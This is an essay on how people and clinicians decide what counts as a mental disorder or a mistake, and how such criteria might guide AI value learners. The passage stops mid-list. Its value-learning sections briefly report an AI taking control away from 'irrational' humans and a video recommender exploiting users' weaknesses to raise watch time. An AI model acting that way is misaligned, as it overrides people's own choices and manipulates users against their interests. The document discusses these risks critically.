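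Opinions can also change a lot while the condition stays the same. In a 1970s survey in Canada and the UK, 22% of secondary school students and 67% of general practitioners called depression a disease. Tikkinen and colleagues compared this with their own results from Finland in 2010, where 75% of laypeople and 94% of doctors outside psychiatry did. The countries and respondents differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the change exactly, but it is hard to explain so large a difference by nationality or age alone.

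### Harm, rarity and stigma

The Finnish respondents reacted to the names of conditions, and someone may call schizophrenia a disease only because she has heard doctors do so. Tse and Haslam (2023) avoided this by writing 61 short descriptions of people, none of which named a condition. Thirty-seven described conditions in the DSM-5, and 24 described other things, such as jealousy, chronic lateness, migraine and a midlife crisis. The participants were 600 US residents, recruited to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity.

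One group of 62 participants rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 6, that each person had a mental disorder. Three similar groups rated "mental illness", "mental health problem" or "psychological issue" instead. The groups used "mental disorder", "mental illness" and "mental health problem" almost as synonyms, but applied "psychological issue" noticeably more broadly. If an average above 3.5, the middle of the scale, counts as a yes, participants judged that 35 of the 61 people had a mental disorder.

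Those 35 did not match the manual very well. They included 26 of the 37 DSM-5 conditions and 9 of the 24 others. (The paper counts eleven of the 35 as outside the DSM-5, but two of those, intellectual developmental disorder and social communication disorder, are in it.) Participants rejected gender dysphoria, social anxiety disorder, insomnia and even delirium, perhaps because some of these seemed bodily rather than mental. They accepted low self-esteem, jealousy, heavy use of social media and persistent complex bereavement disorder, a forerunner of prolonged grief disorder that the DSM-5 then listed only for further study. Most Americans judged a description of someone whose grief will not ease to be a disorder, whereas most Finns did not consider grief a disease when given only its name.

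A separate group of participants rated the same people on eleven features, such as distress, rarity and whether most people would want to stay away from them. Tse and Haslam found that the features fell into four clusters, which they used to predict the disorder ratings.

- Harm was the strongest predictor. A condition one standard deviation higher on harm scored about 0.48 points higher on the six-point scale.
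- Rarity came next, at 0.26 points.
- Stigma and blame followed, at 0.22.
- A cause in the person's surroundings rather than in their biology added 0.13.

Together the four accounted for 73% of the variation between conditions. They would predict any one person's judgments much less well, because averaging over dozens of raters removes individual differences.

The stigma figure is most relevant to whether disapproval affects what people call a disorder. Among conditions that seemed equally harmful and rare, those that people shun were more likely to be called mental disorders, and this effect was nearly half as large as that of harm. But this is a correlation, and people may instead shun someone because they think he has a mental disorder.

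Disapproval alone was clearly not enough for participants to call something a disorder. They did not count recurrent cheating, selfishness, faking illness, poor hygiene or procrastination as mental disorders, though few people approve of them.

The harm result also needs some caution, because one feature in that cluster, that the person "needs psychiatric treatment", is nearly the same judgment as the one it is supposed to predict. None of the eleven features covered whether something inside the person had failed, so the study couldn't show whether people care about that. Tse and Haslam suggest that when people call a condition rare, they may be inferring an inner failure.

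### Three versions of one boy

An experiment can test whether people care about inner dysfunction. *Should the DSM-IV Diagnostic Criteria for Conduct Disorder Consider Social Context?* (Wakefield, Pottick and Kirk, 2002) started from a conflict in how the DSM-IV treated conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules and violate other people's rights. The manual's text told clinicians to make the diagnosis only if the behaviour came from an inner dysfunction, not if it was a reaction to a bad environment. But the criteria listed only behaviour, so a clinician who relied on them would never ask about the cause.

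The researchers gave clinically experienced graduate students of psychology and social work descriptions of young people who all met the criteria. One version gave only the symptoms, a second suggested an inner dysfunction, and a third suggested a reaction to a bad environment. The students judged that the young people had a disorder when the description suggested an inner dysfunction, but not when it suggested a reaction to the environment. Differences in how much help the young people seemed to need, or how long the trouble seemed likely to last, did not explain the result. Wakefield, Kirk and colleagues had given similar descriptions to 250 social work students in an earlier study, *Disorder attribution and clinical judgment in the assessment of adolescent antisocial behavior* (1999).

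*Treating the Child or Syndrome* (Pottick, Tian and colleagues, 2017) describes how the stories were written for a larger survey, posted to practising clinicians in 2000. The main character, Carl, shows four of the fifteen listed symptoms, one more than the diagnosis requires. In the environmental version, gangs dominate his school and one preys on him. Terrified, he joins a rival gang for protection, and his bad behaviour disappears when he is elsewhere. In the inner-dysfunction version, his behaviour seems irrational and out of proportion. He turns on almost anyone around him, continues after moving to a much kinder place, and shows little empathy or concern about consequences.

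The survey reached 1,540 psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, who averaged more than twenty years in the field. More than 90% judged that Carl had a mental disorder when the story suggested an inner dysfunction, about 70% when it gave only his symptoms, and about a third when it suggested a harsh environment. Hsieh and Kirk (2003), in *The effect of social context on psychiatrists’ judgments of adolescent antisocial behavior*, reported the same pattern among 483 psychiatrists. These appear to be the psychiatrists from the same survey, so their answers are not a separate replication.

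In the inner-dysfunction version, 84% of clinicians thought psychiatric medication would be at least somewhat effective, compared with 13% in the environmental version. Clinicians' beliefs about the cause seem to affect how they would treat the boy as well as how they would label him.

These results support the harmful dysfunction analysis, at least as a description of what people mean by "disorder". They also make it unlikely that clinicians use the word for any behaviour they dislike, since Carl does the same bad things in every version.

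However, the two Carls differ in more than the source of their behaviour. One is a frightened boy who joined a gang to stay safe, and the other hurts people indiscriminately and doesn't care. Most readers will like the first much better, so both sympathy and an inference about what has failed could affect whether they call each boy disordered. To separate these influences, researchers would need to describe a likeable boy with an inner dysfunction and a cold, calculating boy who has good reasons to behave badly.

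Some evidence suggests that sympathy does not explain the whole effect. Pottick and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Hsieh, in which clinicians' beliefs about the cause of the behaviour accounted for part of the effect, leaving the rest unexplained. Clinicians tended to see a disorder if they blamed something like poor impulse control, and tended not to if they blamed harsh discipline or family conflict.

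Volkmar (2002) called the experimental situation "contrived" in *Considering Disruptive Behaviors*, an editorial in the journal that published the students' results. This matters because the stories supply the information that real clinicians have the most trouble getting. A psychiatrist seeing a sullen boy may never learn that a gang was hunting him. Her situation is then closest to that of the clinicians who saw only symptoms, most of whom diagnosed a disorder.

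Carl's race also varied. In some copies he was white, in others Black, and in others he was Carlos, who had moved from Mexico instead of Oklahoma. A separate analysis of the same data found that, with the rest of the story held constant, clinicians were more likely to judge that the white boy had a disorder. Pottick and colleagues suggest that clinicians may expect more antisocial behaviour from Black and Hispanic boys, or may hold cultural stereotypes about them. Prejudice may have led to too few diagnoses here, though the usual worry is that it leads to too many. A Black boy with the same internal problem might be sent to court instead of being treated.

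### Katie's decisions

Carl's story changes what has gone wrong with him, whereas Varga and Latham (2024), in *What is mental health and disorder?*, kept the inner fault the same and changed the facts around it. They described Katie, an ordinary woman who can't make slow, deliberate decisions. Even when she tries to think something over, a fast, intuitive choice comes first. They added that most experts think people need both kinds of decision-making.

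The researchers varied whether a genetic mutation or her upbringing caused Katie to be this way, whether her quick decisions nearly always turned out well or badly, whether she minded being like this, and whether her society valued or disvalued it, which made sixteen versions. Each of the 347 American participants who passed the comprehension checks read one version. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Katie had a mental disorder and that her decision-making was dysfunctional.

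| What changed | "Has a mental disorder" | "Is dysfunctional" |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions turn out badly / well | 4.03 / 2.99 | 5.43 / 3.70 |
| Katie minds / doesn't mind | 3.83 / 3.19 | 4.97 / 4.16 |
| Genetic cause / upbringing | 3.85 / 3.17 | no significant difference |
| Society disvalues it / values it | no significant difference | no significant difference |

In the right-hand column, ratings of "dysfunctional" rose by 1.7 points when Katie's decisions turned out badly and by 0.8 when she disliked the way she was. This is surprising because she lacks the same ability in all sixteen versions, so the ratings should not have changed if the word described only how her mind works.

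When Varga and Latham accounted for the dysfunction ratings, neither the outcome nor Katie's own view had any further detectable effect on the disorder ratings. This may mean that people learn how the condition is going for Katie, conclude that something is dysfunctional, and then call it a disorder. The statistics alone can't establish that order, because each participant gave both ratings about the same story. Someone who had already decided that Katie was disordered might agree that she was dysfunctional to be consistent.

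The results fit Wakefield's analysis badly. On his view, the dysfunction should be the same in every version, and the society's values should help determine whether it is harmful enough to be a disorder. Instead, participants' ratings of dysfunction differed between versions, and they ignored the society's values. This matters less to Boorse, who meant to define a concept from medical theory rather than the everyday concept.

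Wakefield could reply that the word "dysfunctional" is ambiguous. People talk about dysfunctional families without implying that natural selection designed families. It seems quite likely to me that someone who reads that Katie can't keep a job and calls her decision-making dysfunctional means only that it works out badly for her. Some of the answers may also reflect a sensible inference, since a way of deciding that nearly always succeeds is weaker evidence of a fault than one that keeps failing. Katie's distress is harder to set aside as a mere attitude, because in the version where she minds her condition, it causes her "profound insecurity and distress", which is itself a harm.

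None of this makes the answers more reliable. Suppose a designer tried to remove disapproval from a set of labels by asking labellers whether each person had a dysfunction. If the labellers answered as Varga and Latham's participants did, their answers would partly reflect how well each person's life was going and how that person felt about it.

The society's opinion had no significant effect on either rating. This is reassuring, but participants learned only what a fictional society thought, whereas many psychiatrists in 1960 disliked homosexuality themselves. To test whether disapproval affects the labels people apply, an experiment would have to measure or change participants' own feelings about the behaviour, which neither the stories about Carl nor those about Katie did directly.

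### Sexual desire and genes

Varga, Latham and Stegenga (2025), in *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire*, applied the same method to a diagnosis that people actually dispute. The DSM-5 lists low sexual interest as a disorder in women if it lasts at least six months and causes distress. Critics say drug companies have an interest in the diagnosis, and that the distress may come from failing to meet other people's expectations.

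The story was about Sarah, or Martin in half the copies, who was in a stable relationship and had unusually low or high sexual desire. The researchers also varied whether the cause was a genetic mutation or upbringing, whether the person minded, and whether their society did. There were 32 versions and 392 American participants, or about twelve people per version.

People were more inclined to see a disorder when the cause was biological (average rating 4.21) than when it was social (3.34). They were also more inclined to think that medicine should deal with it. Katie's genetic mutation had the same effect.

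Neither Boorse nor Wakefield could easily accept this. Katie would be just as unable to deliberate if her upbringing had caused the problem as if a gene had. The environmental version of Carl is different, because he behaves normally once he is safe and so shows no sign of a lasting fault. Participants in the later experiments seem to have treated a trait's origin as evidence about whether it is a disorder, even when the stories described the same trait and Sarah's story described her mutation as "otherwise benign".

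The experiments changed the cause of a single condition, so they are better evidence of how a biological cause itself affects the label than Tse and Haslam's comparison of different conditions. Tse and Haslam's participants gave slightly higher disorder ratings to conditions with environmental causes, which also seems to conflict with the experiments. But the conditions with the plainest biological causes included migraine and multiple sclerosis, which few people would call mental.

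Sarah and Martin also got higher disorder ratings when they minded, averaging 4.38 against 3.16 when they didn't. As with Katie, this difference disappeared when the researchers took ratings of dysfunction into account. Participants were more willing to support medical treatment when the person minded, and this difference remained. So people seem to judge whether to help someone separately from whether she is ill, at least when she wants the help.

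The researchers expected that people might apply a double standard to women's and men's desire, but they found no evidence of one. That may be because the stories were written too tidily or because the participants leaned liberal. The society's opinion had no clear effect of its own here. It did interact with three other factors in the dysfunction ratings, in a complicated way the researchers couldn't interpret, but with about twelve people per version, this may be noise.

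### The youngest children in the class

Answers about imaginary people may not match the labels that professionals give to real ones. School records provide a useful check, because some children's birth dates put them in a class where nearly everyone is older.

Suppose the age cutoff for starting school is 1 September. A boy born on 31 August joins a class in which some children are almost a year older, while a boy born one day later starts the following year and is one of the oldest in his class. There is no reason to expect attention disorders to be more common among children born on one of those days than on the other. If doctors diagnose ADHD more often in the boys born on 31 August, something besides the boys' own minds is affecting the diagnosis.

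The systematic review *Individual child factors affecting the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* found twelve studies on children's age within their school year, from nine countries including the USA, Taiwan, Finland and Germany. In all twelve, the younger children in a year were more likely to have a diagnosis. The studies took their diagnoses from medical records, parents' reports or insurance claims, so a quirk in one kind of record can't explain the pattern. School cut-off dates fall in January in some countries and September in others, so the youngest children are born at different times of year. That makes it unlikely that the month of birth itself is responsible, say through winter infections.

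The likely explanation is that adults compare the youngest pupils with the wrong children. Frisira, Holland and Sayal (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis*, note that adults expect these pupils to match the behaviour and schoolwork of older classmates, though they are likely to be less mature. A boy of six and a quarter who fidgets as much as most children his age looks restless beside children of seven. In Boorse's terms, the adults are using his school class as the reference class when they should use his age group. Boorse's theory gives a clear and usable answer here, but many actual diagnoses seem to ignore it.

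The effect doesn't show that ADHD is unreal, or identify which children have been wrongly diagnosed. If doctors diagnosed ADHD in 60 of every 1,000 of the youngest children in a school year and 40 of every 1,000 of the oldest, perhaps 20 of the younger children were wrongly diagnosed, or perhaps teachers overlooked 20 of the older ones, whose extra months help them hide real difficulties. The figures would be the same in both cases, and wouldn't show which 20 children to look at again.

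This can happen even if nobody disapproves of the younger boys. A teacher may be fond of a boy and refer him because she wants him to get help. So a label can be unreliable without any dislike being involved, and a criterion that checks only for disapproval would miss it.

### Mistaken means and disapproved ends

People also call ordinary choices mistakes, without suggesting that anyone is ill, and they can mean two different things by it. A woman who takes the northbound train to get to a town in the south has made an error about means, because the train won't take her where she wants to go. If her brother says that going there at all is a mistake, he thinks she has made an error about ends, meaning that she wants the wrong thing.

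People seem to be good at allowing for mistakes in how others pursue their goals. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked people to infer a character's goal. In one task the character moved around a grid where locked doors blocked its way to some gems, and in another it stacked blocks. The researchers compared people's guesses with those of several computer models. A model that allowed characters to confuse their goals, plan badly or slip while carrying out a plan matched people's guesses better than models that assumed near-perfect behaviour.

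If the character walks past the only key and gets stuck at a door, someone watching can point to the step where it went wrong, and doesn't conclude that it wanted to stand there. Observers can do this because the gems are in plain view and the rules are fixed, so anyone can check whether a step leads to a gem, whether or not they think gems are worth having.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied choices that nobody can check in this way. One participant, the "choice architect", decided which sums of money, paid at different dates, another participant could choose from. An architect could, for instance, prevent the other person from taking a smaller sum early rather than a larger sum later.

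Architects often removed the impatient options even though they could give advice instead, because they believed this would benefit the people whose choices they limited. The architects' behaviour in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies, so it was not just a product of the artificial setting.

There is a respectable argument for stopping some impatient choices, but it applies only when one of the sums is available immediately. Many economists think immediate money tempts people into choices they would reject if they decided in advance, so someone who takes ten euros today over fifteen next month may be making an error by his own standards. Someone who prefers ten euros in one month to fifteen in two has no immediate money to tempt him, so his choice is better evidence of what he wants. Choice architects removed the impatient options in that case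 too, even though choosing them isn't an error by economists' usual standards.

The researchers then asked where the architects' idea of a good choice came from. The architects acted as if they wanted to bring other people's choices into line with their own ideals. This explanation fitted their behaviour better than the possibility that they were removing options they themselves struggle to resist, as someone who can't stop eating biscuits might keep them away from a friend. Removing options for that reason would at least have been an attempt to prevent a kind of error.

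This is very close to a disapproval label, except that the people applying it were sincere and meant well. The psychiatrists of 1960 would have said they were trying to help, so asking labellers whether they are trying to help would not identify the labels that rest on their own preferences.

People interfere less with a choice when the chooser is well informed. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) ran two experiments in which participants could interfere with someone else's choice, and varied how much that person knew about it. Full information reduced the rate of interference by more than 60%, so if 50 in every 100 participants would interfere with an uninformed choice, fewer than 20 would interfere with an informed one. Much of the interference in such settings therefore seems to be a response to ignorance, which is an error about means. Interference that remains when the chooser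 knows everything relevant is more likely to reflect disapproval, though some participants may still have doubted that he would use the information well.

Real complaints often mix the two kinds of error. When friends say that a man was out of his mind to sell his house, one may mean that he believed a false rumour about falling prices, while another may think that a father ought to own his home. Sale prices in the man's street could show that the first friend is wrong, but they have no bearing on the second friend's view.

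## Turning a criterion into an assumption for a value learner

Suppose a man sells his house and his friends call the sale a mistake. A value learner has to infer whether he got what he wanted or blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observing his behaviour is enough to settle this.

### Many explanations of the same behaviour

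The proof starts with a person's policy, written π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. The reward, R, gives each act in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns the reward into a policy, so p(R) = π. A planner can be perfectly rational, a little forgetful or very bad at getting what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows all of π, so it has nothing left to observe, but it still has to work out p and R.

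Any reward can be made to fit the man's behaviour. Suppose the learner guesses that he cares only about collecting stamps. It can pair this reward with a planner that produces his policy π whatever reward it receives, and the pair will correctly predict everything he does. Nobody's mind works that way, but the learner can't reject such a planner from π alone, without already having some idea of how minds work.

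An enslaved man might stay on the plantation when a guard stands at the gate and run when there is no guard. If he ran past a guard, he would be captured. If he ran when there was no guard, he would go free. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Explanation | Value of each outcome | How he chooses | Guard | No guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound planner, wants freedom | freedom 1, staying 0, capture −1 | always takes the act with the best outcome | stays | runs |
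| Broken planner, wants to stay | staying 1, freedom 0, capture 0 | takes the best act if there is a guard, the worst if not | stays | runs |
| Reversed planner, wants capture | capture 1, staying 0, freedom −1 | always takes the act with the worst outcome | stays | runs |

The broken planner is Cartwright's drapetomania, a supposed disease that makes a contented slave run away. A system would open the gate for the man if it assumed the sound planner, and bring him back if it assumed either of the others. Watching him longer wouldn't settle which planner is right. If he also refused an offer of money to stay, a defender of the broken planner could add that as another exception.

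Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, doesn't help in general. It does count against the broken planner, which needs a special exception for unguarded gates. But Armstrong and Mindermann found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any that fit. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

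- **(p_π, 0)**: the person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- **(p_g, R_π)**: the person wants exactly what he does. R_π is 1 for every act he performs and 0 for every other act, and the "greedy" planner p_g takes whatever has the highest immediate reward. He never makes a mistake.
- **(−p_g, −R_π)**: the person dislikes everything he does, and the planner always takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward. Everything he does is a mistake.

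In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives π, so no such explanation can be much shorter than π itself. These three are simple because each adds only a few lines to π.

The reversed planner in the table is an example of a general problem. Given any planner p, we can define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) fits a person's behavior, then (−p, −R) fits it too, and the minus signs make the description hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

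Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complicated than the absurd ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", but they argue that a sensible explanation has to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible explanation of their behavior would have to include the size of the effect for each.

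*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and had a program infer their rewards. When the program assumed the wrong planner, treating a systematically biased person as someone who just makes random slips, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. When it had the correct model of the bias, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. For example, a far-sighted driver might merge the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals it by trying to overtake.

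Chan and her co-authors used simulated people because nobody has a list of real people's true rewards to check against. They point out that to draw up such a list, an experimenter would have to assume which biases had affected people's behaviour and answers.

### The dispute between Szasz and his critics

The dispute over whether mental illness is a myth has the same structure. Suppose a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is washing her hands for the thirteenth time in a row, although her skin has split and it hurts. Caplan, who restated Szasz's view in economic terms, would say she has a sound planner and an extreme taste for washing.

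Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, argues that she wants to stop but can't keep her urges under control. On this account, people have spontaneous urges that lead to action unless they suppress them. The woman can suppress any single urge to wash, but she may have hundreds a day, and suppressing them all is unpleasant and uses up the attention she needs for everything else. Both accounts predict that she will wash a thirteenth time.

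Sripada's best evidence is that people with OCD, depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) go to clinics month after month to undergo demanding treatment, which is hard to explain if they are already doing what they most want. But going to a clinic is also behaviour, so a follower of Szasz can explain it by adding another preference, such as a wish to placate other people. Caplan makes a similar argument about alcoholics, saying that expressing regret is a good way for them to deflect social and legal sanctions. Sripada replies that someone who cared that much about other people's reactions would simply stop the behaviour that annoyed them.

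That reply makes the preference account look strained, and most people would reasonably side with Sripada because they assume that long effort and sacrifice show what a person really wants. This is a good assumption, but they bring it to the case rather than infer it from the woman's behaviour.

Caplan accepts part of this conclusion. He wrote in 2006 that better empirical research can't resolve disputes about whether something is a mental illness, and that only ethical reasoning might. Alexander disagrees with him about nearly everything else here, but grants that neurobiology alone can't prove him wrong. The impossibility result doesn't support Caplan's own account, though, because the claim that the woman prefers to wash also assumes something about her planner.

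### Borrowing the assumptions people share

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs that don't come from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a roughly sensible way to get it. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. A normative assumption favours one pair of planner and reward over another pair that predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such an assumption to David Hume's argument that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

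Researchers who infer values from choices have to supply this kind of assumption themselves. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that its method can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, "at fine resolution and with calibrated uncertainty". This is consistent with the impossibility result because the method starts from a model of how people turn values into choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggested that a learner could get its normative assumptions from the judgments of irrationality that people share. Almost everyone agrees that a shopper whose offer depends on her social security number is making a mistake. *Normative assumptions*, an essay that develops the idea, considers a shopper who offers less because the seller has insulted her. That seems less clearly a mistake, and it seems perfectly rational if the exchange is going to be broadcast. Something other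 than the goods changes her offer in each case, but people call only the first a bias because they think an insult matters to people and a random number doesn't matter to anyone.

So a judgment that someone is irrational depends on a view of what matters to people, and disapproval can easily affect that view. In 1960 most Americans thought that a wife and children mattered to any normal man. A learner looking for judgments that people agreed on would have found this one along with the judgment about the shopper. Later observations would not have corrected it, because a gay man with a sound planner behaves exactly like a man whose planner keeps leading him away from the wife he wants.

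Having other people mark the biased judgments doesn't solve the problem. As *Normative assumptions* points out, this is "just asking humans again", and some people's biases then determine which of other people's statements are believed. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, add that programmers may insert such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors or apply labels that seem obvious to them.

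Wrongly labeling a person's behavior a mistake can do a lot of harm, because a system that serves his real wants has a reason to overrule his mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann write that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human."

Even accurate knowledge of people's errors can be dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos and earns a point whenever the user watches one to the end. When it knew users' tastes and weaknesses, they finished about 77% of its videos, against about 46% for a system that always chose the video they would like best. But its users would have been better off doing something else with their time, while users of the other system benefited from watching.

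### Recent attempts to correct for bad judgments

Developers of chatbots already train them on fallible human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns from the comparisons to score new answers. The usual method treats every comparison as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead asked a second language model to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias had influenced each comparison. They then gave the comparison a weight of

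1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so the learner almost ignores it.

The researchers trained a model on data in which three of every four comparisons favoured the biased answer. It then chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. A model that gave all the comparisons equal weight fell to about 2%. So a learner can do well on data in which most of the judgments are wrong.

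The method works only if something other than the majority can identify which judgments are wrong. On 21 kinds of bias that the second model identified with more than 85% accuracy, using the weights in training improved results by more than 80 percentage points. On four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point.

The biases in the tests also had answers that could be checked. In one puzzle, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No similar rule tells us whom a man should love. Horter and colleagues left out the test cases on stereotyping because they regarded it as a social bias rather than a cognitive one, although those cases are the closest to disapproval.

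They acknowledge a risk of paternalism and answer that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This limit is sensible, but the second model learned from human writing, which contains plenty of disapproval, so it would need a separate safeguard if someone asked it about desires.

Another approach looks for what different judges have in common. Suppose three people compare answers, and one favours long answers, another flattery and the third a confident tone. If all three also favour accuracy, a program could keep that shared influence and discard the rest. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a method of this general kind can isolate the unbiased influences under certain conditions, one of which is that no irrelevant influence affects every judge. A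 prejudice that a whole society shares breaks this condition. If all three judges disliked gay men, the program would keep that dislike along with accuracy.

### The criteria as assumptions

Since behaviour doesn't supply a normative assumption and agreement may supply a bad one, a designer might look to the criteria for disorder. Each criterion can become a rule for when the learner treats a choice as the planner's error. Otherwise, the learner treats the choice as evidence of what the person wants.

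| Criterion | Treat a choice as an error when | Data the learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion (Szasz) | an identifiable abnormality in the person's brain produces it | brain examinations, and knowledge of which abnormalities affect which choices |
| Typical function (Boorse) | it comes from a mental part that does less for survival and reproduction than is typical for the person's age and sex | scores for each mental function by age and sex, and knowledge of which choices depend on each |
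| Evolved function (Wakefield) | it comes from a mechanism that can't do what natural selection shaped it to do | evidence about past selection, the person's mechanisms and their surroundings |
| Harm (Wakefield) | it harms the person by the standards of their culture | surveys of those standards, and records of how people's lives go |
| Incentives (Caplan) | no reward or threat would change it | trials that offer people different rewards and penalties |

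Boorse and Wakefield developed their criteria to define disease and disorder, not to find out what people want, so the designer of a value learner is responsible for any fault in using them for that purpose.

**Lesions.** The lesion rule would occasionally class a real preference as an error, because brain damage can change what a person wants as well as how well he pursues it. Suppose a small stroke leaves an accountant with a new passion for cooking. His doctor can see the damage on a scan, and the passion began the same week. The rule would class his cooking as an error, although he enjoys it and does it well.

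Looking inside the person is still a promising idea, because it gives the learner evidence besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets as if his is even stronger, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her move is the same either way, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she bets when she expects to win or to lose.

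This works only if we know what each part of the procedure stands for. In a computer program we might trust the variable names, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. A lesion gives us much less information than the procedure would, because we can tell from it that some tissue is damaged but not whether that tissue held one of Alice's aims or helped her pursue it.

Boorse and Wakefield both connect the mind's functions with survival and reproduction. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related idea, that apparent errors might be good strategies for the environments our ancestors lived in. They objected that this would show what people want only if people mainly wanted whatever natural selection favours, and people certainly don't.

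The objection is serious for both function rules, because a learner using them would measure people's choices against goals they may not have. Under Boorse's rule, a gay man's desire would count as an error. Under Wakefield's, the verdict would depend on a disputed fact about human evolution, which has no bearing on whether the man wants what he seems to want.

The rules also miss errors. A man who is trying to lose weight eats a whole packet of biscuits and is furious with himself. His craving for sugar is typical and probably works as it evolved to, so under both rules the learner would conclude that he wanted the biscuits and buy him more. The rules could miss excessive optimism in the same way. If natural selection favoured people who overrated their chances, a gambler's overconfidence would be working as it evolved to, but it would still lose him money he wanted to keep.

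Function is a better guide for abilities people need regardless of their goals, such as perception and memory. Someone who wants freedom and someone who wants to stay both need to see whether there is a guard at the gate. A designer could therefore apply the function rules to these abilities but not to desires. That restriction is itself a normative assumption, but people who disagree about how to live could probably accept it.

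Data for the harm rule would be the easiest to collect, but by itself the rule would treat any unpopular way of life as a series of errors. If a woman gave up a good salary to become a street preacher and her neighbours thought money mattered more, the rule would count each day of preaching as a mistake.

The verdicts would also depend on whom the designer asked. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A learner that moved between two such countries could reach a different conclusion about what a traveller wanted, although the traveller hadn't changed.

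Wakefield requires both harm and dysfunction, which makes the harm rule much safer. If a choice must meet both conditions to count as an error, the harm test can only remove choices from the learner's list of errors. This protection disappears if the learner treats harm as evidence of dysfunction, as clinicians often do.

**Incentives.** Caplan's rule comes closest to what a value learner needs, because he designed his test to separate what people want from what they can't help. The test also requires the learner to experiment instead of just watching. But π already includes what a person would do if someone offered him money or held a gun to his head, so the test results are more of that person's behaviour. They separate wants from errors only if the learner assumes that choices which respond to incentives are preferences.

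Once the learner has made an assumption about the kinds of people it might be watching, experiments can help. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs. Suppose a gambler sees nine in ten of his wins correctly but mistakes three in ten of his losses for wins. On a machine that pays out half the time, he sees a win on 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of his plays, so he behaves exactly like a gambler who sees every result correctly on a machine that pays out 60% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which gambler is which.

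They then let the observer interfere by making an option fail several times in a row. A clear-sighted user gives up on the option, but a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because he explains away bad results when he expects good ones. In simulations, this separated the two kinds of user about 90% of the way within 16 to 27 rounds. The method fails with someone who overlooks some of his wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, since he sees the forced failures just as a clear-sighted user does.

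Real people may also persist out of habit, a taste for risk or a change of goals, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of user in the model. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 forced failures would drive real users away, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice.

Caplan's rule would miss many errors because, as Sripada argues, control can fail over months even if it succeeds at any given moment. Suppose a man with ADHD faces 200 distractions a day and resists 98% of them. A single test would nearly always find that he can concentrate when it matters, yet he loses his place four times a day and his work suffers. The learner would conclude from the test that he likes being disorganised.

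The false errors are more disturbing. Some people won't give up what they value most for any reward or threat, and Caplan himself says that a failure to respond to incentives makes inability highly likely, not certain. If a designer ignored that caution, a man who ran from slavery again after every whipping and would have run with a gun pointed at him would fit the rule. The learner would class his running as something he couldn't help and conclude that he might really want to stay.

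## Filtering a set of mistake labels step by step

None of the criteria can reliably determine on its own whether a choice is an error, but each can provide evidence about a particular label. If a doctor names an ability and shows that it has failed in his patient, we have a reason to believe him that we lack when he can only point to conduct he dislikes. The procedure below uses the criteria as evidence in this way. It is assembled from the literature, and nobody has built or tested it as a whole.

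The most similar method comes from *VariErr NLI* (2024), which looks for errors in language data where people have judged whether one sentence follows from another. People often disagree on these judgments, sometimes because one of them made an error and sometimes because both readings are reasonable. To separate the two cases, the method collects an explanation with every label and then a judgment of whether the explanation is valid. Mistake labels are harder to filter, because people largely share a standard for what follows from a sentence but not for what is worth wanting.

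### Five questions about a label

1. Does the label criticise how the person pursues what they want, or the wanting itself?
2. Would the label change if the description differed in some fact that cannot bear on malfunction?
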